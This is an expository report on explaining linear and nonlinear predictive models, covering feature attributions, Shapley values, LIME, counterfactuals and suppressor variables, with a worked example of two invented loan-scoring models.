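# Explaining linear and nonlinear predictive models, and the goals explanations serve

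## Models, predictions and kinds of explanation

A predictive model is a mathematical function that takes facts about a case and estimates something unknown, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a tumour is malignant, or what an apartment will sell for. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models in decisions about people. Those people, as well as developers and regulators, often want to know why a model gave the output it did. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to answer that question.

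How hard a prediction is to explain depends a good deal on the form of the model. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In a nonlinear model, the effect of an input can change with its own value or with the values of other inputs, so a single list of fixed weights can't describe the whole model. Linear models are still somewhat less clear than their reputation suggests. People also want explanations for different purposes, such as finding a fault in the model or contesting a refusal.

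### Learning from examples

The models discussed here come from supervised learning. The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* describes the task as using a collection of examples, each with inputs and a known output, to predict the output of a new example from its inputs alone. The output is called the *target*, the inputs are also called *features*, and the examples with known outputs are the training data. A bank can use past borrowers as its examples, their incomes and payment records as inputs, and whether they defaulted as the target. But the bank may not want to base future decisions purely on past inequities, as the chapter cautions.

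During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a function to minimize some measure of error, such as the sum of squared differences between the function's outputs and the known targets. Developers then test the trained function on held-back examples. Leblanc (2023) points out in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that people use the word "model" loosely for the algorithm, the trained function and the whole family of functions that the algorithm searches. Here, "model" means the trained function.

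This procedure requires no reason for a prediction, and the usual measures of success need only the predictions and the correct answers. Lipton (2016) infers from this, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, that anyone who also demands an interpretation must care about something those measures leave out.

### Model families

A second text with the title *Supervised Machine Learning* has a linear model small enough to work by hand. From the records of male customers, an algorithm estimated this equation:

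predicted weight = 3.80 × height + 7.32 × chest − 386.23

For a height of 70 and a chest of 40 (apparently in inches), the sum is 266.0 + 292.8 − 386.23, or about 173 pounds. Every linear model computes a weighted sum like this one, however many inputs it takes. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no targets, counts as linear because it also computes a weighted sum, which it then converts into a probability with an S-shaped curve. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and, as Lipton reports, gives interpretability as a reason.

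An additive model replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve. Its score is s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₚ(xₚ), where each s is a function of one input only. The risk of an illness might rise slowly with age up to sixty and steeply after it, which no single weight can express. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe these generalized additive models as an extension of the linear model that still adds up the inputs' contributions. A reader can plot each curve separately, because no input's contribution depends on any other input. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when one input's effect depends on the value of another. Caruana and colleagues extended additive models with terms for pairs of inputs, and they argue that people can still read these terms as heat maps.

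A decision tree is a sequence of questions, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. Trees can easily represent interactions between variables, because a question low in the tree applies only to the cases that reach it.

Tree ensembles combine many trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while boosting adds up small trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Model families can overlap. Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his 2025 textbook on interpretable machine learning, that boosted trees with only one split each add up to roughly an additive model. Deeper trees bring back interactions between features, and an ensemble of a thousand trees is too large for a person to read.

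A neural network passes its inputs through layers, each of which multiplies by learned weights and then applies a nonlinear transformation. One prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar says a human has no chance of following them all. François Chollet, quoted at the start of the first *Supervised Machine Learning*, says that boosted trees and deep learning (networks with many layers) dominated the industry from 2016 to 2020, with boosted trees used for structured data and deep learning for perceptual problems such as image classification.

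### Inherent or post-hoc, local or global

A person can understand some models by looking at them. A March 2025 draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), defines an inherently interpretable model as one that holds its criteria and decision process "in an intelligible way in its structure or content". Access to a model's parameters is not enough to meet this definition, since a structure with millions of them is usually unintelligible.

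Interpretability comes in degrees. Molnar would call a model entirely interpretable only if it is very simple, such as a linear model with few inputs or a very short tree, and he hesitates even then. In larger models, a person can still inspect a regression's hundreds of coefficients one at a time, or follow the path through a tree that led to one prediction. Leblanc adds that the degree depends on who is examining the model, so two competent people may disagree about the same model without either being wrong.

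A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. Some of these methods use the model's internals. Others are *model-agnostic*, meaning they only alter the inputs and record how the output changes. People mostly use post-hoc methods on opaque models, but they can also use them on linear models.

A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, and a *global* one concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. This distinction is independent of the previous one, as the taxonomy in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) makes explicit. Reading all of a short decision tree gives a global explanation without any post-hoc method, and tracing one patient's path through it gives a local one. For an opaque model, an analyst can get a global explanation by shuffling one input's values across the dataset and measuring how much the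 model's error grows. Local post-hoc methods are more varied, and most of the definitions below concern them.

### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

Authors do not agree on terminology. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia. Seven of them used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, while the others drew a clear distinction. In *GFGE* (October 2026), Zhong still found the terminology inconsistent.

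Some of the definitions conflict outright. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) includes a table of definitions from the literature. In that table, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "explanation" for a second model built to imitate an opaque one. Broniatowski uses it for an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output, which is nearly the opposite. Miller treats "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) uses "explainability" for methods that score input features and "interpretability" for understanding a model's internals. The final version of the ISO/IEC document, from September 2025, uses "explainability" as the umbrella term.

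From here on, this report mostly follows Rudin's usage, which Marcinkevičs and Vogt also adopted for convenience, but it uses "explanation" more broadly. An *interpretable* model is one whose own form a person can follow. An *explanation* is any account of why a model gives its outputs, whether someone reads it off the model or a post-hoc method produces it. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. The report uses "explainability" only in the name of the field.

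### Kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* gives each input a score meant to measure its importance, either to one prediction or to the model as a whole. If a model classifies a patient as having the flu, sneezing might get a large positive score and the absence of fatigue a small negative one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers many methods for computing these scores, including ones based on gradients, perturbed inputs and simplified substitute models. The methods can produce different scores because "importance" has no single definition.

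The *Shapley value* is one such definition. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players. In an example from *Shapley Values*, a later chapter of Molnar's textbook, a model predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment when the average prediction is €310,000. The Shapley value divides the difference of −€10,000 among the apartment's features. One possible division is +€30,000 for the nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, €0 for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats.

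To arrive at such numbers, imagine the features entering a room in random order. Features already in the room have the apartment's own values, while the absent ones take values from other apartments in a reference dataset. Each time a feature enters, the prediction changes, and the feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In symbols, with p features and v(S) for the average prediction when only the features in the set S are present, feature j receives

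φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction in the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A feature that never changes the output gets a score of zero, and features that contribute equally to every set get equal scores. For a random forest, one can compute the scores for each tree and average them. Only the Shapley value has all of these properties.

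Shapley values depend on the choice of reference dataset. Molnar computed them for a model that predicts the sex of penguins, first comparing against all the penguins and then only against penguins of the same species. In the second comparison, body weight was the reason for one male's low predicted probability of being female. Both explanations are valid because they explain the prediction relative to different groups.

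A *local linear surrogate* is another way to produce an attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and the flu patient above is their example. LIME first breaks a case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the case with some parts missing and records the model's output for each. Finally, it fits a small linear model to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and the weights of this linear model are the explanation.

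LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), in the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues. L measures how badly g imitates the original model f near the case x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω penalises complexity. For text, they cap the number of words that may have a non-zero weight. The simple model can be faithful around x and wrong elsewhere. It can also fail at x itself if f is highly nonlinear even there, or if the features g uses cannot represent what determines f's output. For instance, no set of image patches can explain a model that classifies photographs as retro because of their sepia tint.

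A *counterfactual explanation* describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refuses someone with an annual income of £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. The comparison holds all other inputs constant. One refusal usually has many counterfactuals. For example, a smaller debt might also have led to an offer. Wachter and colleagues consider the smallest sufficient change ideal, but they accept that several different counterfactuals may help a person more, especially when some inputs cannot be changed. They also leave open how to measure "smallest" across inputs as different as income and age.

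A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. If a lender's model refuses everyone under 18, then being 17 is a sufficient reason for refusal, regardless of salary. *Methods Overview* calls rules of this kind anchors. Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals serve different needs. The 17-year-old learns from the sufficient reason that their age guarantees a refusal, and from the counterfactual that being 18 would change the decision.

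*Example-based* explanations point to other cases instead of to inputs. A diagnostic program might show a doctor earlier tumours that resemble the current one. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also includes in this category methods that identify which training examples most influenced a prediction.

### Two loan models

Two invented models for loan applications give a numerical example of how linear and nonlinear models differ. Each computes a score from three inputs: income in units of 10,000, the number of missed payments, and years at the current address. A score of zero or above means approval.

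Model L is linear:

L = 0.4 × income − 1.0 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address − 1.5

Model N is the same except that missed payments count only when years at address are under 5. The effect of missed payments therefore depends on years at address. This dependence is called an interaction, and it makes N neither linear nor additive.

The applicant has an income of 3, one missed payment and 4 years at the address. Under L the score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.5 = −0.9, and the lender refuses the loan. Four years is under five, so the missed payment counts in N too, and the score is again −0.9. A reference applicant with an income of 4, no missed payments and 6 years at the address scores 1.6 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.7 under L. The special rule in N makes no difference to a person with no missed payments, so N also gives 0.7.

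| | Income (10,000s) | Missed payments | Years at address | Score under L | Score under N | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 3 | 1 | 4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Refusal |
| Reference applicant | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Approval |

For each person, the two models produce the same score and decision. They differ only for someone who has missed at least one payment and has lived at the same address for five years or more, and neither person fits that description.

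## What the coefficients of a linear model tell, and what they do not

A weight in a linear model is the change in the score when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. In model L, one more missed payment lowers the score by 1.0 for every applicant. Model N has no single number for this, because the effect of a missed payment depends on the applicant's years at address.

The three weights and the constant of L therefore describe the whole model for all applicants. But people who read weights usually also hope to learn about borrowers or patients, and weights can mislead them badly about that, even in a model with only two inputs.

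### Constant effects that add up

Since no input changes the effect of another, the difference between two people's scores splits cleanly into one part per input. Each part is the weight times the difference in that input. For the refused applicant and the reference applicant, model L gives:

| | Weight | Applicant minus reference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (10,000s) | 0.4 | 3 − 4 = −1 | −0.4 |
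| Missed payments | −1.0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | −1.0 |
| Years at address | 0.1 | 4 − 6 = −2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −1.6 |

The total equals the gap between the two scores, −0.9 and 0.7, and the missed payment accounts for most of it. Counterfactuals can be computed with simple division. The applicant is 0.9 short of approval, so either 22,500 more income (0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 units) or nine more years at the address would be enough. Without the missed payment, the score would be 0.1, which is also enough for approval.

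In logistic regression, the constant effect holds for the score but not for the probability. Suppose the lender converts L's score into a probability of repayment with the usual S-shaped curve. Without the missed payment, the applicant's probability would rise from 29% to 52%. For someone whose score rises from 3 to 4, the same change would raise the probability only from 95% to 98%. In both cases the odds of repayment grow by a factor of about 2.7.

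Several attribution methods give back the weights when an analyst applies them to a linear model. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input, is simply the list of weights. The Shapley value takes one more step. When an input enters the room, a linear model's average prediction changes by the same amount whichever inputs are already there, and the average of identical changes is that same change. The Shapley value of input j is therefore

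φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ in the reference dataset)

as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, also note. If the reference dataset contains only the reference applicant, the Shapley values are the contributions in the table. LIME's local weights come out roughly proportional to the model's own. So post-hoc methods of this kind add little to a linear model's weights, and they share whatever is wrong with reading those weights.

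### Suppressor variables

Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and baseline blood pressure changes with age. A model with both inputs can correct each patient's blood pressure for this baseline and so diagnose the disease more accurately. To do this, it must put a weight on age, even though old and young patients have the disease equally often. A doctor who sees that weight may well conclude that age affects the risk.

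*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) introduces suppressor variables with a two-input example. A suppressor is an input that has no association with the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another input. Let the first input be the signal plus a disturbance, X₁ = Z + D, and the second be the disturbance alone, X₂ = D. Then X₁ − X₂ = Z, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 recovers the signal perfectly. The two weights are equal in magnitude, but X₂ alone predicts no better than chance.

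The effect does not need such a perfect copy of the noise. In the general version, which goes back to a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and others, the class Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and

X₁ = Y + H₁,  X₂ = H₂

The noise terms H₁ and H₂ follow a joint normal distribution, independent of Y, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier is linear. Its weights are proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance matrix times the difference between the two class means. That difference is (2, 0), because only X₁ shifts with the class, and the multiplication gives weights proportional to (s₂², −c·s₁·s₂). Dividing the second by the first gives

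w₂ / w₁ = −c·s₁ / s₂

The best guess of H₁ from X₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)·X₂, and the optimal model subtracts this guess from X₁.

Wilming and colleagues plot the case with noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The ratio is then −0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about −1.01, so the uninformative input gets a slightly larger weight in absolute value. Using this input improves the model, because subtracting the guess cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29 and raises accuracy from about 87% to about 97%. With variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative input, so ranking inputs by weight doesn't show which ones are informative either.

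These weights are optimal, and more data would only bring an algorithm closer to them. The weight on X₂ correctly describes the model, since raising X₂ by one unit with X₁ fixed changes the score by w₂. A reader goes wrong only by inferring from this weight that X₂ differs between the classes in the data.

Common tests of faithfulness cannot detect this mistake. Many of them remove or scramble an input and check whether the predictions get worse. The predictions do get worse without X₂, so an explanation that calls X₂ important passes, and it is accurate as a description of the model.

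### The Pattern correction

The 2014 paper also proposed a remedy, now known as Pattern, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs:

a = Cov(X) · w

Each entry of a is the covariance between one input and the model's score. In the numerical example, X₁ has a variance of 1.8 (1 from the class and 0.8 from the noise), X₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. With w₁ set to 1 and w₂ to −1.012,

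a₁ = 1.8 × 1 − 0.506 × 1.012 = 1.29

a₂ = 0.506 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.012 = 0

The second entry is zero for any correlation and variances, because its two terms, c·s₁·s₂ and −c·s₁·s₂, always cancel. The optimal model removes everything in its score that varied with X₂, so the two have no covariance.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested Pattern against other methods on 8 × 8 pixel images, using linear classifiers trained on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each. The class determined two blobs on the left side of the image. An unrelated disturbance produced two blobs along the top, one of which overlapped the signal in the upper left corner. The right half of the image therefore held no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left corner.

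Each method's score measured how well it ranked the class-related pixels above the rest, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. When the signal was strong, Pattern came close to 1, while LIME and two methods based on shuffling an input's values stayed around 0.6. The shuffling methods gave the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, much more importance than the lower left, which contained only the signal. The score is a fair test of whether a method finds class-related pixels, but it doesn't test whether the method describes the classifier correctly, because the classifier did use the upper right corner.

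### The statistical association property

This benchmark is based on a criterion that Haufe and colleagues call the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives non-zero importance only to inputs that are, on their own, associated with the target. It need not give importance to every such input, since the model may ignore some of them.

Most popular methods lack the property. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for each method's result for X₂ in the two-input example. The gradient, LIME, permutation importance and SHAP, the usual approximation of Shapley values, all give X₂ a non-zero score. So do partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output at each value of one input. The nearest counterfactual always changes X₂ as well as X₁.

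Pattern and a few other methods that take account of correlations in the training data give X₂ a score of exactly zero. But using the correlations does not guarantee a zero score. One variant of SHAP fills in absent inputs with values that are realistic given the present ones, and it still assigns importance to X₂. The score it gives X₂ even depends on the value of X₁.

Haufe and colleagues argue that the property is necessary for the main uses of explanations: checking models and data, making scientific discoveries, and finding out what to change to get a better outcome. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease has no use for a list of suppressors. The argument is weaker for other uses. They acknowledge that a developer may want to know every input the model uses, in order to drop the rest. That developer needs a list that includes the suppressors, and the plain weights provide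 one. A regulator who finds a weight on a protected attribute needs to know both that the model uses the attribute and whether the attribute is related to the target, since the model may be using it to predict the target or only to remove noise.

### Extensions to nonlinear models

The curves of an additive model can cancel noise just as the weights of a linear model can, so a steep curve does not imply that its input is associated with the target. The data also do not always determine the curves uniquely. For instance, adding 1 to one curve and subtracting 1 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe several such ambiguities and urge restraint in calling these models interpretable.

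*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) introduced PatternGAM, which extends the Pattern idea to additive models. It replaces the covariance between an input and the score with the covariance between the input's curve and the score. Because raw curves can have any scale, a separate one-input logistic regression then rescales each one. On XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images with known important pixels, PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual reading of the curves.

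The same team applied the method to a model that predicts deaths from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV dataset. In slides from March, Clark and colleagues (2026) show that the model used one input that was uninformative about mortality. Another input was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction. The true relationships in real data are unknown, so these findings illustrate the method more than they validate it.

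PatternLocal extends the idea to any model, one prediction at a time. It starts with a local linear surrogate, for example from LIME, and then measures how each input covaries with the surrogate's output among real training cases near the one being explained. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) describe the method and compare it with other attribution methods on XAI-TRIS, using 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels per dataset and neural networks with at least 90% accuracy. PatternLocal was clearly the best when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and it also beat the other methods when the shapes could move and rotate.

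With moving shapes and correlated noise, however, two simple edge detectors did as well or better. Edge detectors don't use the classifier, so a method can score well on this benchmark without explaining the model. The shapes have sharp outlines, which edge detectors find easily. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where edges were less clear, PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better in the examples shown. Gjølbye and colleagues also report physiologically plausible results for recordings of brain activity. This is weaker evidence because nobody knows the correct answer for those recordings.

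The comparison also depended on each method's settings, which Gjølbye and colleagues tuned on separate images whose important pixels they already knew. Tuning every method this way is fair to the competing methods, but a hospital with a real diagnostic model has no such images. PatternLocal also needs enough training data close to each case, and inputs that mean the same thing from one case to the next, as they do in medical scans taken in a standard position but not in holiday photographs.

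### Inputs that matter only together

The statistical association property fails on a simple function called XOR, short for "exclusive or". The inputs are two fair coin flips, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one flip doesn't help predict the target, which is 1 half the time whether that flip is heads or tails, but the two flips together determine it completely. A method with the property must give both inputs zero importance even when the model predicts perfectly, so it cannot explain the predictions.

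The XOR example matters because proponents of the property recommend it for models of every kind. The example is not an objection to Pattern on linear models, since no linear model can compute XOR from the two coins. It also matters for choosing inputs. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) shows that any procedure that ranks inputs by their individual association with the target puts such pairs at the bottom of the list before evaluating them together.

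Pattern can also miss a feature's effect when there is no interaction. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) uses the formula Y = 4X₁ + 2X₂ to show that correlated inputs can predict better together without interacting. Suppose Y is a student's exam result, with 4 points for studying the night before and 2 for sleeping well. A quarter of the students who sleep well have studied, compared with three quarters of those who sleep badly. The good sleepers then average 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 points, and the bad sleepers average 4 × ¾ = 3 points. The covariance between sleep and the result is zero, so Pattern gives sleep no importance, although sleeping well adds 2 points to any student's result.

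Two of the property's proponents have since conceded the main point. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, write that looking at inputs one at a time "is in general not sufficient" to explain their relevance. They illustrate this with a product of two coin flips. (As printed, with the coins coded 0 and 1, each coin is in fact associated with the product. The example works with −1 and +1, which makes it XOR.)

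Their solution changes how the Shapley value treats the other inputs. In their main example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes after the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and breakfast raise glucose. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains the reading. A Shapley value based on these observed associations therefore counts a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. The new version, cc-Shapley, calculates what would happen if someone *set* the other inputs to given values instead of observing them. Setting the glucose level breaks its connection with breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero importance. In the coin example, setting one coin doesn't change the other's influence on the target, so both get credit.

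In this version, an input must get zero importance if the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, has no open path between that input and the target. For most graphs this agrees with the original property. XOR is an exception, because each coin influences the target without being associated with it. PatternLocal also departs from the original wording. When Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on an XOR-like problem with an added suppressor, it reduced the suppressor's importance almost to zero but kept the two inputs that mattered jointly.

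The new version is more convincing, but it requires knowing the causal graph, which data alone usually cannot determine. Breakfast and sleep show why this knowledge matters. An optimal model uses each input, and neither shows an average difference in the target when taken alone. Yet sleep improves the exam result, while breakfast does not affect whether the patient has diabetes. Neither the weights nor Pattern distinguishes the two cases.

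### Unstable, engineered and numerous weights

Correlated inputs can make individual weights unstable even when every input is informative. Suppose a lender records income before and after tax, and rescales the two figures so that they are nearly equal. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 then give almost the same predictions, and small chance differences in the training data determine which weights the model learns. The predictions can stay accurate while the weights, and even their signs, change from one training set to the next. In the two-input example, the formula for the optimal weights contains the factor 1/(1 − c²), which multiplies small errors in the estimates. This factor is about 3 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 50 at 0.99.

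Weights also depend on the model's other inputs. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Vulnerable people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch the flu. If the model has no input for vulnerability, the weight on vaccination partly reflects it. Interpreting a single weight as a causal effect is even riskier.

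The inputs themselves may also lack a plain meaning. To compete with neural networks, linear models often need inputs that experts have constructed by hand, whereas the networks can work from nearly raw data. Model N, for example, is linear in a new input that equals the number of missed payments for people with under five years at their address, and zero for everyone else. This input has a weight of −1.0. But years at address also helps determine the new input, so its own weight of 0.1 no longer gives its full effect on the score. For an applicant with one missed payment, going from four years to five raises the score by 1.1.

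No one can keep thousands of weights in mind at once, and Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Training methods that set most of the weights to zero leave fewer to examine, but Haufe and colleagues point out that an input with a nonzero weight may still be a suppressor.

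## Why no single number describes an input's effect in a nonlinear model

A linear model's weights describe the model completely, though they can mislead people about borrowers or patients. One number per input can't describe a nonlinear model completely, because an input's effect on the score can depend on its starting value, the size of the change and the other inputs. Attribution methods still report one number per input, but they handle these dependencies differently, so two correct calculations for the same prediction can give very different numbers.

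### Bending effects and interactions

The simplest complication is that an input's effect can depend on the input's own value. Suppose a hospital's risk score includes the term d², where d is a patient's deviation from normal body temperature in degrees. One more degree adds 3 to the score of a patient who is already one degree above normal, but subtracts 1 from the score of a patient who is one degree below. If the deviations are symmetric around zero, the average slope is zero, even though temperature affects almost every patient's score. This is the only complication in an additive model, and a plot of each input's curve is enough to show it.

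When inputs interact, a plot of one input is no longer enough to describe its effect. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses an example model with the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by +3 in half the cases and by −3 in the other half. The average effect of x₁ is zero, even though its effect is not zero in any individual case.

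Any function of p inputs can have a separate term for each input, each pair, each triple and so on, which makes 2ᵖ − 1 possible terms besides the constant. With ten inputs, that is 1,023 terms, compared with ten weights in a linear model. A trained model may need only a few of these terms, but nobody can tell which from the type of model alone.

Dividing the cases into groups sometimes helps. Model N is linear on each side of its five-year threshold. Below it, N is identical to L, and above it, N is L without the weight on missed payments. Two short lists of weights therefore describe N completely. GRANITE searches for such groups automatically, using a decision tree. Herbinger and colleagues tried it on models that predict hourly bike rentals from ten inputs. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so no single curve could describe the hour's effect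 on both.

To measure the remaining interactions, they compared each case's curve with the average curve of its group. With trees three levels deep, which allow at most eight groups, only 3 to 4% of the original discrepancy remained. They acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly. If x₂ in the example above could take any value, the slope of x₁ would be different for each value, so a small number of groups would not be enough.

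### Parameters and features without a plain meaning

A single parameter of a neural network usually has no meaning on its own. A common type of network unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. If someone doubles the weights and any constant term in z, then halves the weights on the unit's output, every prediction stays the same. A reader therefore cannot interpret the size of one weight without knowing the weights around it, and a large network has millions. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, Leslie (2019) warns that many models work with correlations among too many variables for human reasoning to follow.

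The inputs and internal features may not correspond to human concepts either. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who wants to know why a filter classified an email as spam. The filter might work from the sender's domain, which Alice understands, or from the whole email as a sequence of zeros and ones, which she doesn't. They argue that the only basic question current explanation methods can answer is how to represent a model as a simple function of attributes that people can interpret.

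This involves two separate problems, which they call approximation and translation. Approximation means finding a simpler function that behaves like the model, and translation means expressing that function in terms Alice knows. A small linear model with familiar inputs needs neither. Both can fail for an image classifier, and even a perfect list of pixel scores doesn't identify what the pixels show. Researchers also look for meaningful features inside networks, but the attribution methods below mostly deal with the inputs.

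### Three answers about one refusal

Answers about an input's effect can be far apart in model N, even though it has only three familiar inputs. Under both L and N, the refused applicant (income 3, one missed payment, 4 years) scores 1.6 less than the reference applicant (income 4, no missed payments, 6 years). Under L, this gap splits into −0.4 for income, −1.0 for the missed payment and −0.2 for years.

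Under N, the effect of the missed payment depends on the order in which the inputs change. Adding the missed payment to the reference applicant first leaves the score unchanged, because this person has lived at the address for six years. Adding it after reducing the years to four lowers the score by 1.0. Each order is equally common, so the Shapley value of the missed payment is −0.5. Reducing the years lowers the score by 0.2 if it comes first and by 1.2 if it comes after the missed payment, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.7. Income's Shapley value is −0.4, as before.

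The table also shows two other ways to measure the same gap. The first changes one input of the reference applicant to the refused applicant's value and keeps the rest fixed. The second changes that input last, after changing all the rest.

| Measure, for model N | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change this input alone | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Shapley value | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
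| Change this input last | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

All three rows would be identical under L. Under N they differ in how they count the interaction, a loss of 1.0 that occurs only when the missed payment and the short residence are both present. The first row leaves it out, the last row counts it twice, and the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model makes either input responsible for half of the loss.

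The gradient of N at the refused applicant is 0.4 for income, −1.0 for missed payments and 0.1 for years, the same as under L. It measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to take the applicant from four years to the threshold. A full extra year reaches the threshold and raises the score by 1.1, from −0.9 to 0.2, so the lender approves the loan. Under L, the same year would raise the score by only 0.1, and the applicant would need nine extra years.

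So years at address has a gradient of 0.1, a Shapley value of −0.7 and a counterfactual of one more year. These numbers don't conflict, because they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, the Shapley value is the input's share of the difference between this person's output and another person's, and the counterfactual is a change that would reverse the decision. Under L, anyone who knows the weight of 0.1 can calculate the other two with simple arithmetic, but under N none of the three can be calculated from the others.

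### Fitting a local linear surrogate

A local surrogate such as LIME accounts for larger changes than the gradient does, because it tests cases at some distance from the original. For tabular data, LIME creates these cases differently than for text or images. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), it first divides each input's range into bins, by default four, with boundaries at the quartiles of the training data. It then draws random values for the artificial cases and records for each input whether the value falls in the same bin as the original. As before, LIME runs the model on the artificial cases and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving closer cases more weight. A setting called the bandwidth determines how fast the weight shrinks with distance.

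For the fit, *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) uses weighted least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. LIME then minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ · ( f(zᵢ) − β₀ − β·z′ᵢ )² + λ·‖β‖²

Here f(zᵢ) is the model's output for artificial case i, z′ᵢ is that case's list of same-bin indicators, πᵢ is its weight, and the coefficients β are the explanation.

The binning alone can hide N's threshold at five years. If one bin runs from three to seven years, the surrogate receives the same input for four and six.

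The size of the neighbourhood matters even without bins. Take the refused applicant, vary only the years at the address in whole steps, and fit an ordinary straight line to N's scores, counting each year equally:

| Years in the neighbourhood | Slope under N | Slope under L |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 8 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

In a neighbourhood of less than a year on each side, the slope under N is 0.10 as well. Each of these is the slope of the best straight line for its range, and none is close to the jump of 1.1 that would get the applicant the loan. The surrogate's coefficient for missed payments also changes with the range. If the artificial cases vary missed payments independently of years, this coefficient is the negative of the share of cases with under five years at the address, for instance −0.6 in the range from 2 to 6 years.

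LIME's users have little guidance for choosing the bandwidth. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, note that the software for tabular data uses 0.75 "with no further explanation". They explained one prediction of a random forest on a wine dataset with three different bandwidths and got three different explanations. At a bandwidth of 0.1, all the coefficients were zero, probably because the artificial cases then carry almost no weight and the penalty on large coefficients dominates. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses LIME mathematically for linear models. Even for these, using a bandwidth of 0.53 instead of 1 removed one input from the explanation.

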